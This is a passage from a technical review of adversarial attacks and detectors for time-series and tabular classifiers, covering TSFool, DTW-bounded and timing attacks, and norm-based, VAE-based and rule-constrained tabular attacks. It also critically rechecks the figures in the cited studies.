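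4. Blend that series towards the misclassified one until it almost reaches the decision boundary.
5. Add a little random noise to push it across.

Both ends of the blend belong to the true class, so the result should still resemble that class. The table gives averages over ten UCR datasets, with perturbation size as a percentage of the data's range.

| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation size | Camouflage coefficient |
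|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 77% | 22.7% | 0.99 |
| C and W | 70% | 5.2% | 0.94 |
| Boundary Attack (uses labels only) | 79% | 3.0% | 0.88 |
| TSFool on the series it selects | 88% | 4.6% | 0.81 |
| TSFool on all test series | 84% | 10.7% | 0.78 |

The success rates overstate TSFool's advantage over rival attacks. On PPOC, a two-class dataset of finger-bone outlines, the network classified 78.69% of series correctly before any attack, and three rival attacks each scored 78.69%, the score an attack gets by flipping every prediction. TSFool avoids that ceiling by starting from series that the network classifies correctly. When Wang and colleagues gave the rivals the same selected series, the best of them reached 84.3%.

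Wang and colleagues also showed plots of ECG200 heartbeats to 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60. In the first test, volunteers saw seven TSFool examples, each plotted over heartbeats from its true class and over heartbeats from the class the network assigned, and chose where it fitted better. They cast 57% of their votes for the true class and 36% for the wrong one, and the rest were neutral. For two of the seven examples, most volunteers chose the wrong class.

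In the second test, people voted on whether the TSFool or PGD version of the same heartbeat looked more like the true class. The TSFool version got the most votes on all seven questions, and 87% of the votes overall. This may be due more to the size of the perturbations than to the camouflage coefficient, because PGD's were several times as large on average across the ten datasets. Voters weren't asked in either test whether a plot looked tampered with, so the votes measure how much a plot resembles a class, not whether a person can detect the change.

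### Changes in timing

L1, L2 and L-infinity compare readings at the same time step, so even a slight delay can count as a large change. Suppose a peak in a heartbeat reads 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0 and the altered version arrives one step later, as 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0. The absolute differences are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, which give an L1 distance of 6 and an L2 distance of √10, or about 3.2. That L2 distance is almost as large as the L2 norm of the original peak, which is about 3.3.

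DTW can match one reading to several. Here it matches the second zero of the original to the second and third zeros of the altered version. It matches each value of the peak to the same value one step later, and the last two zeros of the original to the final zero of the altered version. The values in each matched pair are equal, so the DTW distance is 0.

DTW can always match each reading with the one at the same time step, so DTW with absolute differences never exceeds the L1 distance. A DTW budget therefore permits every perturbation that an equal L1 budget permits, plus many shifts and stretches. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa proposed DTW as a limit on attacks in 2022. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, they argued that a perturbation within an ordinary norm budget can turn a series into a genuine member of another class, and that training on such examples would teach a network to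 classify incorrectly. On ECG200, Wang and colleagues measured an average DTW distance from the original of 0.64 for their own attack, TSFool, and 1.17 for PGD.

DTW has the opposite weakness, because it can discount timing differences that affect a diagnosis. An irregular interval between heartbeats is a symptom, but DTW can stretch one interval to match another while adding little or nothing to the distance. A small DTW distance therefore doesn't ensure that the true label is unchanged.

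Pialla and colleagues used DTW to check whether SGM had changed the true class of each series. They gave each SGM example the label of its nearest neighbour under DTW and compared it with the label that the original received. On 18 datasets, most labels stayed the same. On three others, all the perturbed series fell into a single class, and the researchers conclude that the true classes had changed. This is doubtful, since real changes of class would be unlikely to put every series in the same class. A mismatch in scale between the perturbed series and the training series could produce the same pattern. Nearest-neighbour DTW is also a classifier that attacks can fool, as Karim and colleagues showed, so its labels are weak evidence of the true class. Digits written in the air give clearer evidence. SGM changed the network's answer for 82.9% of them, and the plotted examples look the same as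 the originals.

Handwriting also allows an attack that changes only timing. A tablet records a pen stroke as a list of points. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) repeatedly insert a point halfway between two neighbours and delete a point elsewhere, until the label changes or a set number of rounds has passed. The attack uses a gradient-based map of the network to estimate how much each point supports the correct label. It deletes the point with the most support and inserts the new one where support is lowest.

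Suppose a pen moves along a straight line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Inserting 0.5 and deleting 4 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5. The L2 distance is 1.8 because several points have moved one place along the list, but the line on the page is identical. On a curve, deleting a point cuts off a small corner. The attack sets no norm budget and relies on keeping the drawn shape to hide the change.

Tamura and colleagues tested the attack on digits, Latin letters and Chinese characters. They report that ordinary attacks such as PGD worked well against the network they were made for but transferred poorly to others. Timing edits did better when the attacker had one attempt against an unknown network, and they left the writing looking more like the original. This helps hide the change from a person looking at the page, but a program that checks pen speed might detect the unusually short and long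 steps.

### Statistical detectors

Pialla and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate original series from perturbed ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector reached 62.0% on BIM, 55.7% on C&W and 54.5% on SGM. SGM's smoothing made detection harder, but the detector was also poor on the unsmoothed attacks. If it made errors equally often on both kinds of series, then even at 62% accuracy it would flag about 380 of every 1,000 original series as perturbed. The researchers suggest that a deeper network might do better.

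That detector learned from examples of each attack, which a defender may not have. An anomaly detector needs no such examples because it flags series that depart from the usual pattern. Wang and colleagues tried four common anomaly detectors, and the table shows the one based on an LSTM network, which had the highest recall for every attack. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

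| Attack | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 71% | 21% |
| HopSkipJump (uses labels only) | 51% | 14% |
| C and W | 34% | 10% |
| TSFool | 32% | 7% |

TSFool was much harder to detect than PGD but only slightly harder than C and W, which also makes small perturbations. With another detector, local outlier factor, C and W was harder to detect than TSFool. The detectors were of little practical use against any of these attacks, since at least 79% of the LSTM detector's alarms were false.

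Neither study tested an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker could add the detector's output to the loss and search for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector. Pialla's detector is a neural network, so the usual gradient-based attacks would apply to it. The reported detection rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't try to avoid detection.

An attacker could also make a detector useless without hiding anything. Tariq and colleagues pushed every anomaly score above the alarm threshold, which would leave operators unable to tell which series need attention.

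## What do L2 and L-infinity attacks do to tabular models, and how noticeable are they?

L-infinity attacks on tabular data usually change almost every numerical feature by the full budget, while L2 attacks mostly make smaller changes. The evidence comes mainly from two studies by one research group.

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, attacked a logistic regression, a linear SVM and a small MLP on five datasets. Adult (census records labelled by income), German Credit and COMPAS (defendants labelled by risk of reoffending) have both numerical and categorical features, while Diabetes and Breast Cancer have only numerical ones. FGSM and PGD had an L-infinity budget of 0.3, while DeepFool, C&W and LowProFool searched for a small L2 change. LowProFool, designed for tabular data, penalises changes to features that correlate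 strongly with the label, because experts are likely to notice those changes.

The benchmark *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, November 2025) extended the comparison to eleven datasets and four models: a logistic regression, an MLP and two transformers for tables, TabTransformer (2020) and FT-Transformer (2021). It dropped LowProFool and added BIM and random noise. An earlier preprint with the same title (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) has further results. Both studies leave out tree ensembles, which have no gradient for these attacks to follow.

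### Four measures of a noticeable change

Neither study asked people to look at the altered records. He and colleagues calculate four measures instead:

- Proximity is the L2 or L-infinity size of the perturbation.
- Sparsity is the L0 count or, in the benchmark, the share of columns changed.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
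- Sensitivity is the sum of |δᵢ|/σᵢ over the numerical features, where σᵢ is a feature's standard deviation. It equals the L1 norm of the perturbation on z-normalised columns.

Deviation is higher when a change breaks the usual relationship between features. Suppose income and credit limit each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.5, although the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are the same.

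The benchmark also reports an outlier rate, the share of attacked records whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution. For two normally distributed features and a 5% significance level, the threshold is about 2.4, so only the second change would count as an outlier.

### Full budgets and smaller steps

The table gives He and colleagues' averages for the logistic regression on Diabetes, which has eight features. PGD's results were identical to FGSM's.

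| Attack | Success rate | Features changed | L2 | L-infinity | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.69 |
| LowProFool | 75.8% | 7.4 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| DeepFool | 78.1% | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| C and W | 75.0% | 8.0 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

C and W matched FGSM's success rate with a quarter of the L2 distance, but it changed all eight features because an L2 attack moves every feature that affects the score, even if only slightly. LowProFool, which is designed to make changes that are hard to notice, was only slightly less noticeable than FGSM.

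The deviation and sensitivity figures cannot be on the scale the formulas define. If the columns run from 0 to 1, no standard deviation can exceed 0.5, so FGSM's sensitivity should be at least 4 and its deviation at least 0.5. The attacks can still be compared if He and colleagues rescaled every attack's figures the same way.

On most of the benchmark's purely numerical datasets, the L-infinity attacks changed about 80% to 100% of the columns, compared with 17% to 80% for DeepFool and 0% to 74% for C&W. On Breast Cancer, however, every attack changed more than 80% of the columns. On Adult, C&W moved records by an average L2 distance of at most 0.13 and DeepFool by 0.30 to 0.41, while the L-infinity attacks moved them by at least 0.64.

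Part of this contrast comes from comparing bounded attacks with minimum-norm attacks, not from the norms themselves. FGSM moves each column by its full budget even if a tenth of that would change the label, whereas DeepFool and C&W try to stop at the decision boundary. Separating the two effects would require a minimum-norm L-infinity attack or a bounded L2 attack, and neither study includes one.

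### Why one-hot categories resist

One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, which holds 1 if the category applies and 0 if it does not. Changing a person's marital status from single to married lowers one column by 1 and raises another by 1. This perturbation measures 2 in L1, 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity.

An L-infinity budget of 0.3 can change a record from 1 "single" and 0 "married" to at most 0.7 "single" and 0.3 "married", which no real form can contain. A program that converts the record back by choosing the largest value would still return "single". "Married" overtakes "single" only if the fall in one column and the rise in the other add up to more than 1, which requires a budget above 0.5.

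Accordingly, FGSM and PGD never changed race, sex or marital status in the five-dataset study, and neither did C and W, whose changes were usually small. DeepFool has no budget. Against the MLP on Adult, it changed marital status in 16.8% of 6,513 records, race in 9.9% and sex in 5.3%. It changed none of them when the target was the linear SVM. He and colleagues point out that the other attacks have no rule that protects such features, so it is the encoding that keeps them unchanged. (Their counts for German Credit are identical to those for COMPAS, probably through a copying error.)

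The benchmark counts a one-hot column as changed even if the category stays the same. When FGSM and BIM attacked neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, they changed most numerical columns but at most 1% of the one-hot columns. Against the logistic regression, they changed 40% to 52% of the one-hot columns. FGSM moves every column with a non-zero gradient unless the column is already at the end of its range, so the unchanged columns suggest the networks passed no gradient back to them. This happens when a model uses a category only to look up a stored list of numbers.

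PGD changed about half of the one-hot columns on every model. He and colleagues attribute this to PGD's projection step, but the random start is a more likely cause, since it is PGD's main difference from BIM. Random noise lowers about half of the columns that hold 0 and raises the rest. Clipping to the valid range returns the lowered columns to 0 but leaves the others raised. If the network passes no gradient to the one-hot columns, the noise remains.

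### What the success rates count

He and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's output differs from the true label, and they divide by all attacked records, including those the model already misclassified. With two classes, an attack that changes no predictions therefore has a success rate equal to the model's ordinary error rate, and one that flips every prediction has a success rate equal to its ordinary accuracy. The figures for Adult, in percent, are close to these two values.

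| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | FGSM success | C and W success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.26 | 14.74 | 84.95 | 69.86 |
| MLP | 85.23 | 14.77 | 84.65 | 45.19 |
| Linear SVM | 85.35 | 14.65 | 84.75 | 14.76 |

FGSM therefore flipped nearly every prediction, correcting the ones that had been wrong. The small gaps are probably there because the researchers attacked only full batches of 64 records. They generated 1,408 COMPAS examples, or 22 batches, from a test set of 1,443. The Breast Cancer percentages are consistent with a single batch of 64, in which one record accounts for the difference between 96.88% and 98.44%.

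An attack can score higher while flipping fewer predictions. On Diabetes, DeepFool scored 78.1% and FGSM scored 75.0%, a difference of four records out of 128. If FGSM flipped every prediction, DeepFool must have left at least four wrong predictions uncorrected.

The C and W attack had almost no effect on the linear SVM. On Adult, the attack's success rate equaled the model's own error rate, and it moved records by an average L2 distance of 0.0006. He and colleagues suggest that the SVM's training loss made the attack ineffective, and they exclude this combination of attack and model when comparing how noticeable the attacks are. Against the MLP, C and W had a success rate of 45.19%, which means it flipped about 43% of predictions if it flipped correct and incorrect ones equally often.

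The attack's settings may explain much of this weakness. In both studies, C and W ran ten rounds of ten steps, or 100 steps per record, compared with up to 200,000 in Carlini and Wagner's own tests. In the benchmark, C and W changed almost no features for the logistic regression on two datasets, jm1 and phoneme, so the search had barely begun. These results are weak evidence of how well a properly tuned C and W attack would do on tabular data.

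The benchmark's success rates follow a different pattern. On Electricity, the attacks reached nearly 100% success against three models whose ordinary accuracy was only 66% to 76%. Flipping every prediction would have corrected the models' original errors and produced a lower success rate, so the attacks must have left most of those errors in place. The two studies' rates are therefore not directly comparable.

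Tuning also affected BIM. Its success against FT-Transformer fell as the budget grew, from 100% to about 40% on the MiniBooNE dataset. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the attack must have failed to find perturbations that worked. When He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, success stayed high at every budget. They also report that attacks needed larger budgets to succeed as often against the transformers as against the simpler models, particularly on Adult, though better-tuned attacks could remove some of that apparent robustness.

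### A distance larger than the budget allows

He and colleagues say they used an L-infinity budget of 0.3 for all comparisons of visibility. Adult has 105 columns after encoding, so no perturbation within that budget can have an L2 norm above 0.3 × √105 = 3.07. Yet the preprint reports an average L2 norm of 4.42 for PGD against the MLP.

The explanation is probably in the preprint's appendix, which lists the budget at which each attack's success rate stopped rising for each model and dataset. For PGD against the MLP on Adult, that budget was 1. Other distances that seemed impossible are also possible with the listed budgets.

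| PGD target | Columns | Largest L2 at 0.3 | Reported L2 | Listed budget | Largest L2 at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, MLP | 105 | 3.07 | 4.42 | 1 | 10.25 |
| COMPAS, FT-Transformer | 58 | 2.28 | 3.14 | 1 | 7.62 |
| Breast Cancer, FT-Transformer | 30 | 1.64 | 2.11 | 1 | 5.48 |
| White wine, logistic regression | 11 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 1.66 |
| Phoneme, logistic regression | 5 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1 | 2.24 |

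PGD's random start could by itself produce most of the L2 norm of 4.42. With a budget of 1, if noise with a mean square of 1/3 remains in half of the 99 one-hot columns, its L2 norm is √(99 × ½ × ⅓), or about 4.1. The six numerical columns can account for the rest.

The journal version repeats the distance of 4.42 but attributes it to the logistic regression. This is probably a mistake, because the preprint lists a budget of 0.3 for that model, which is too small to produce that distance.

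If He and colleagues did use a different budget for each model, some of their comparisons between models are invalid. On house_16H, a housing dataset, L-infinity attacks moved records by 0.91 to 0.95 for the logistic regression and TabTransformer, but by only 0.29 to 0.36 for the MLP and FT-Transformer. They suggest that the models' decision boundaries differ in complexity. However, the listed budgets are 0.3 for the logistic regression and TabTransformer and 0.1 for the other two models, which alone would produce a threefold difference in how far the records moved.

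### How many records become outliers?

On COMPAS, the Mahalanobis test flagged every record altered by an L-infinity attack as an outlier, whichever model was attacked. For the L2 attacks, it flagged 22% to 51% of records altered by DeepFool and 6% to 9% of those altered by C&W. On Adult, the rates were at or near 100% for L-infinity attacks, 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for C&W.

The results were less clear on other datasets in the preprint. On Electricity, L-infinity attacks turned 60% to 88% of records into outliers. On Breast Cancer, even the L2 attacks did this to 67% to 93% of records. But BIM, an L-infinity attack, produced only 11% outliers against TabTransformer on phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds.

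The test also flags records that no attack has changed. On jm1, a dataset of software defects, C and W changed essentially no features for the logistic regression, yet the test still flagged at least 16% of the resulting records as outliers. Those records must have been unusual to begin with. The same could be true of most of the 6% to 9% flagged on COMPAS, where C and W's average L2 distance was at most 0.07. To measure how many outliers an attack creates, researchers need to subtract the rate for unaltered records, which the preprint does not give.

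This result also suggests that the benchmark's software measured deviation as the distance from the average record. The benchmark defines deviation that way, but its formula for the outlier rate uses the distance from the original record. Under that formula, an unchanged record would have a distance of zero and could never be an outlier.

One-hot columns cause a further problem. The columns for each categorical variable always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the software needs a workaround to calculate a Mahalanobis distance. In a record with 1 for "single" and 0.3 for "married", the columns no longer add up to 1, and the record's distance depends on the workaround. This cannot explain all the outliers on COMPAS, because FGSM and BIM reached an outlier rate of 100% against neural networks without changing any one-hot columns.

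The preprint by He and colleagues combines L2 distance, sparsity, outlier rate and sensitivity into one score, where lower means less noticeable. They found that DeepFool best balanced success and concealment. The score is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on its smallest values. Because small values are good here, one good value can hide poor ones, although the authors chose it to make a weakness on any one measure count heavily. An attack with the values 0.01, 1, 1 and 1 would score about 0.04, well below their limit of 0.181 for an imperceptible attack. The four separate measures are a safer guide than the ranking.

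### Has the true label survived?

He and colleagues describe a COMPAS record that DeepFool altered to fool the logistic regression.

| | Age | Prior offences | Length of stay | Age category | Race | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 0 | 0 | Over 45 | Caucasian | Medium-low |
| Altered | 18 | 38 | 799 | Over 45 | Native American | High |

The original record described an 80-year-old with no prior offences, but the altered one describes an 18-year-old with 38, for whom "high risk" is a reasonable label. The model's new answer is probably right, so the altered record is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, although the study counts it as a successful attack. Anyone checking the record would also notice that it places an 18-year-old in the "over 45" category.

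DeepFool probably made a much larger change than necessary. It gave another defendant, aged 83, exactly the same new age, number of offences and length of stay, so these values are probably the ends of the columns' ranges. FGSM flipped nearly all of this model's predictions without changing any column by more than 0.3.

A likely cause is that DeepFool followed the slope of the model's probabilities instead of its raw scores. A raw score of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 98%, where the curve is almost flat. Extending that slope puts the decision boundary about 27 units away instead of 4. The Breast Cancer results fit this explanation. DeepFool's average L2 distance was 1.70 for the logistic regression but 0.39 for the linear SVM, which has no probability curve. FGSM flipped almost as many of the logistic regression's predictions at an L2 distance of 1.53, so DeepFool cannot have been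 finding the smallest L2 changes.

The same error could explain the change of race. Once the numerical columns had reached their limits, only the categories could still change. This was rare for the logistic regression on COMPAS, happening in 8 of 1,408 cases.

A less extreme example comes from the Diabetes data. The patient is 24 years old, and the logistic regression originally predicted no diabetes.

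| Version | Glucose | Insulin | Body mass index | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 71 | 30.2 | 24 |
| C and W | 136 | 69 | 43.2 | 24.3 |
| DeepFool | 160 | 51 | 49.0 | 32.7 |
| LowProFool | 199 | 31 | 67.1 | 41.7 |

All three versions changed the prediction to diabetes. On the glucose test used here, a result below 140 is normal and 200 or more indicates diabetes. The C and W version still has a normal result, so it comes closest to being a real adversarial example, although the patient has gone from moderate to severe obesity. LowProFool's version has a body mass index that He and colleagues consider unrealistic, and its glucose result is one point below the diabetic threshold, so a doctor might well agree with the model's new prediction.

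Even the example that He and colleagues use to introduce the benchmark is doubtful. They describe the changes to a German credit application as minor yet realistic. The loan grows from 2,384 to 4,606 marks and its term from 24 to 31.3 months, while the applicant's age falls from 64 to 58.6. The model's prediction changes from "no default" to "default", but a loan almost twice as large may really be riskier.

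None of the four measures tests whether the true label is still correct. A perturbed record can be close to the original and well within the normal range of the data, yet describe someone who belongs in the other class. Checking the label requires domain knowledge or a model of how the outcome depends on the features. Rules that keep features consistent would prevent the mismatch between age and age category, but they would not by themselves preserve the label.

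### L1 attacks on tables

Neither study includes an L1 attack. In the preprint, He and colleagues list the distance measures used in six earlier papers on tabular attacks. Only one of these, a 2022 paper by Zhou and colleagues on a defence that groups continuous values into bins, used L1 alone.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of total deviation (the L1 norm), which is at least the squared L2 norm divided by the L-infinity norm and at most the L2 norm times the square root of the number of features changed. For the logistic regression on Diabetes, these bounds give about 2.1 for FGSM and between 0.25 and 0.55 for C and W, so FGSM's total deviation was roughly four to eight times as large for the same success rate.

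An attack designed for L1 should need less total deviation than an L2 or L-infinity attack, because it would concentrate the change on the features with the largest weights, which in this model are glucose and body mass index. The altered record might then differ from the original in only one value, a much sparser change than any attack in the table makes, but that value would be one of the first a doctor checks.

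## What does a norm mean when columns have different units, types and rules?

A single budget ε treats every column of a table alike. Within that budget, the attacker may change each column by any fractional amount, in either direction and independently of the rest. Few real tables have columns that can all change this way. One example is a loan record with four min-max scaled columns (the figures are invented and leave out interest).

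| Column | Value | Range | Change allowed by an L-infinity budget of 0.1 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 20 to 70 | 5 years | Nobody |
| Term in months | 36 | 36 or 60 | 2.4 months | The applicant, but only to 60 |
| Loan amount | 18,000 | 0 to 36,000 | 3,600 dollars | The applicant, by borrowing less |
| Monthly instalment | 500 | 0 to 1,000 | 100 dollars | Nobody directly, since it is the amount divided by the term |

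FGSM might turn this record into one for a 40-year-old who wants to borrow 14,400 dollars over 38.4 months at 400 dollars a month. Nobody could submit that application, because the applicant is 35, the lender doesn't offer a 38.4-month term, and the monthly instalment would be 375 dollars, not 400.

Switching to 60 months only requires ticking one box on the form, and it lowers the instalment to 300 dollars. But this change has size 1 in L-infinity, 1.02 in L2 and 1.2 in L1, so it exceeds a budget of 0.1 under all three norms. An L-infinity budget large enough to allow it would also let the attacker set the age to anything between 20 and 70.

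### Weights, separate budgets and costs

The smallest departure from a plain norm is to weight the columns. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, introduced LowProFool, which looks for a perturbation with a small weighted L2 size:

√((v₁δ₁)² + (v₂δ₂)² + …)

The weight vᵢ is higher for more predictive features, where experts are more likely to notice a change. For a linear classifier with weights wᵢ and margin m, the dual-norm formula still applies with wᵢ replaced by wᵢ/vᵢ, so the smallest weighted size that reaches the boundary is m / √((w₁/v₁)² + (w₂/v₂)² + …). The best features to attack are those that move the score a lot but attract little attention. If every vᵢ equalled the size of wᵢ, all the ratios would have the same size and no feature would be a better target than another.

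Weights can make a change of age expensive, but no finite weight forbids it. Nor do they stop a term of 38.4 months.

Erdemir and colleagues proposed non-uniform budgets in 2021. In the simplest version, each column has its own limit εᵢ, so an attack can move a linear score by at most |w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + … . In the loan record, a limit of 0 would keep the age fixed and a limit of 1 would allow the longer term. These limits would still allow a term of 48 months, and the attacker could lower the loan amount while raising the instalment.

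Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso suggested in 2022 that researchers consider what each change costs the attacker and what it gains. If the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the total is a weighted L1 norm:

c₁|δ₁| + c₂|δ₂| + …

The cheapest attack on a linear classifier changes only the feature that moves the score most per dollar. It costs m / max(|wᵢ|/cᵢ), where m is the required change in score, wᵢ is the weight of feature i, and cᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Suppose an applicant's risk score has to fall by 0.4, and every 1,000-dollar reduction in the loan lowers it by 0.05 but costs the applicant 100 dollars in inconvenience. Borrowing 8,000 dollars less would change the decision at a cost of 800 dollars, which is worthwhile for an applicant who values the loan at 2,000 dollars but not for one who values it at 500. The budget therefore depends on the attacker's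 gain and differs between applicants.

Reading a weighted L1 norm as the total cost of a change has limits. A norm gives δ and −δ the same size, but asking for a larger loan may cost an applicant nothing, even if asking for a smaller one does. Switching to a 60-month term has one fixed cost, since an applicant can't switch partway. The costs also have to be estimated, and a fraudster's costs are hard to observe.

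### Staying close to the data

A different approach drops the column-by-column limit and asks for records that resemble real ones. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each record into a short code and reconstructs the record from it. Their codes have 8 or 16 numbers. The attack works as follows:

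1. Train the VAE on the table.
2. Compress the record under attack into its code.
3. Search for a small change to the code that makes the classifier mislabel the reconstructed record. The objective is that of the C and W attack, with the L2 size measured on the code.
4. Reconstruct the record from the changed code.

The VAE outputs one category for each categorical column, so a record can't be 0.7 single and 0.3 married. Because the VAE was trained on real records, it also tends to keep related columns consistent.

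The researchers tested the attack on six datasets and three kinds of model. The table gives the results for an MLP, in percent. FGSM had an L-infinity budget of 0.5. "Outliers" are altered records whose codes lie unusually far from those of the training data.

| Dataset | FGSM success | FGSM outliers | VAE attack success | VAE attack outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.6 | 100 | 98.0 | 17.8 |
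| Covertype (forest types) | 92.4 | 100 | 88.7 | 36.1 |
| Adult | 95.8 | 78.2 | 51.0 | 16.5 |
| Electricity | 59.6 | 0 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Pendigits (pen strokes) | 77.0 | 0 | 90.8 | 5.5 |
| German Credit | 98.7 | 78.0 | 9.4 | 0 |

On phishing, the VAE attack matched FGSM's success rate and produced far fewer outliers. On Adult it also produced far fewer outliers, but its success rate was little more than half of FGSM's. On two datasets FGSM produced no outliers. The outlier test favours the VAE attack because it measures distance among the VAE's own codes, and the attack keeps each record's code close to its starting point. A detector built without this VAE might flag more of the altered records.

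German Credit has 1,000 rows, too few to train the VAE well. Even with no attack, the VAE reconstructed only 74% of the categories correctly.

He, Stevens and colleagues also tried to make the attack change fewer features by adding an L1 penalty on the reconstructed record. On Adult, the strongest penalty cut the average L1 size of the changes from 4.45 to 2.55 and the attack's success rate from 51% to 29%, but the average number of features changed only fell from 4.66 to 4.55 of 12. An L1 attack on the record itself could change a single column, but this attack changes the code, where each number affects several columns.

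A record can resemble real data and still be invalid. A VAE can learn that instalments are roughly the amount divided by the term, but its output may still be a few dollars out, and a program that checks the form would reject it. The true label may also change, because the researchers trained the VAE to keep the classes apart in its codes, so a code that moves towards another class may describe someone who really belongs there.

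### Attacks that obey written rules

Constrained attacks take the rules as given. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds:

- Mutability rules list the features an attacker cannot change, such as age.
- Boundary rules set each feature's lowest and highest value.
- Type rules state whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category.
- Relation rules link features, for example by requiring that an applicant has no more open accounts than accounts in total.

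A gradient attack cannot follow a rule that is only true or false, so the attack turns each relation rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the violation. For "a = b" the penalty is |a − b|, and for "a ≤ b" it is the larger of 0 and a − b. If a record must satisfy two rules, the attack adds their penalties, and if satisfying either rule is enough, it uses the smaller penalty.

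For the impossible application above, the rule "term = 36 or term = 60" gives a penalty of 2.4, the smaller of 2.4 and 21.6. The instalment rule gives |400 − 375| = 25. If the attack adds these in raw units, 25 dollars count for about ten times as much as 2.4 months, so the penalty also depends on the choice of units. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which looks for the smallest L2 change that satisfies the rules, addresses this by giving each rule its own adjustable multiplier.

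The gradient part of the attack, CAPGD, extends PGD:

1. Start from the original record and, in a separate run, from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss minus the penalties, so that a step can raise the loss, reduce violations or do both.
3. Take a step and project the result back into the budget.
4. Combine this step with the previous one, in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25, and project again.
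5. Repair the record. Restore frozen features, bounds and types, then overwrite any feature that a formula determines with the formula's value.
6. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if progress has stalled, by the same test as in Auto-PGD.

Repairing the impossible application would return the age to 35 and the term to 36 months, then recalculate the instalment as 14,400 / 36 = 400 dollars. Someone could submit the repaired application, and its remaining change has an L2 size of 0.14. It may no longer fool the classifier, because the repair undoes the changes to age and term. The repair can also push a record outside the budget, which the next round's projection corrects. The repair enforces equations exactly, while the penalty handles inequalities between features.

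MOEVA, a slower attack from 2022, is a genetic algorithm and needs no gradients. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and retains the best for the next generation. It scores each record on whether the classifier mislabels it, how far it is from the original and how badly it breaks the rules. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on records where CAPGD fails.

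### CAA against five architectures

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on phishing detection (63 features, 14 relation rules), credit scoring (28 features, 9 rules), botnet detection (756 features, 360 rules) and survival in intensive care (186 features, about 30 rules). They attacked five neural networks built for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet are transformer-based, RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, STG learns which features to use, and VIME first trains on unlabelled rows.

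The L2 budget was 0.5. The researchers attacked only one class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans, and only records that the model classified correctly. An altered record that broke a rule counted as a failed attack. The table gives the percentage accuracy on that class before and after CAA.

| Model | Phishing | Credit | Botnet | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 8.9 | 69.5 → 7.9 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 75.5 → 45.9 |
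| RLN | 94.4 → 10.8 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 97.8 → 94.0 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| VIME | 92.5 → 49.5 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| STG | 93.3 → 58.0 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 77.6 → 63.8 |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 11.0 | 67.4 → 0.4 | 96.1 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 5.3 |

On the credit data, the five models' accuracies were within about three percentage points of each other before the attack and more than 50 points apart after it. A bank that chose among them by accuracy before the attack would have learned almost nothing about their robustness.

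Repairs and adaptive steps made the attack much stronger. Against TabTransformer on phishing, CAPGD cut accuracy to 10.9% in about a second. LowProFool left it at 93.6%, and CPGD, an earlier penalty-based attack with a fixed schedule of step sizes, left it at 91.9%. As expected for an attack that ignores the rules, LowProFool found valid adversarial examples for only three records across all datasets and models.

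Robust accuracy on the botnet dataset depended heavily on the attack's search. CAPGD found no valid adversarial examples against any of the five models, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero. RLN appeared to keep 94% accuracy, but when Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA for 1,000 generations instead of 100, RLN and VIME both fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG withstood the longer search. Raising the L2 budget to as much as 5 had little effect, so with 360 rules to satisfy, search time mattered more than the distance allowed.

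Researchers still needed a norm after adding rules. Simonetto and colleagues kept L2 because nobody had compared the proposed measures of visibility with each other or with human judgement. They consider it suitable for both numerical and categorical features. But in one-hot columns scaled from 0 to 1, any change of category has an L2 size of 1.41. Unless they scaled categories differently, a budget of 0.5 would rule out every such change, including those an applicant could easily make.

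### TabularBench

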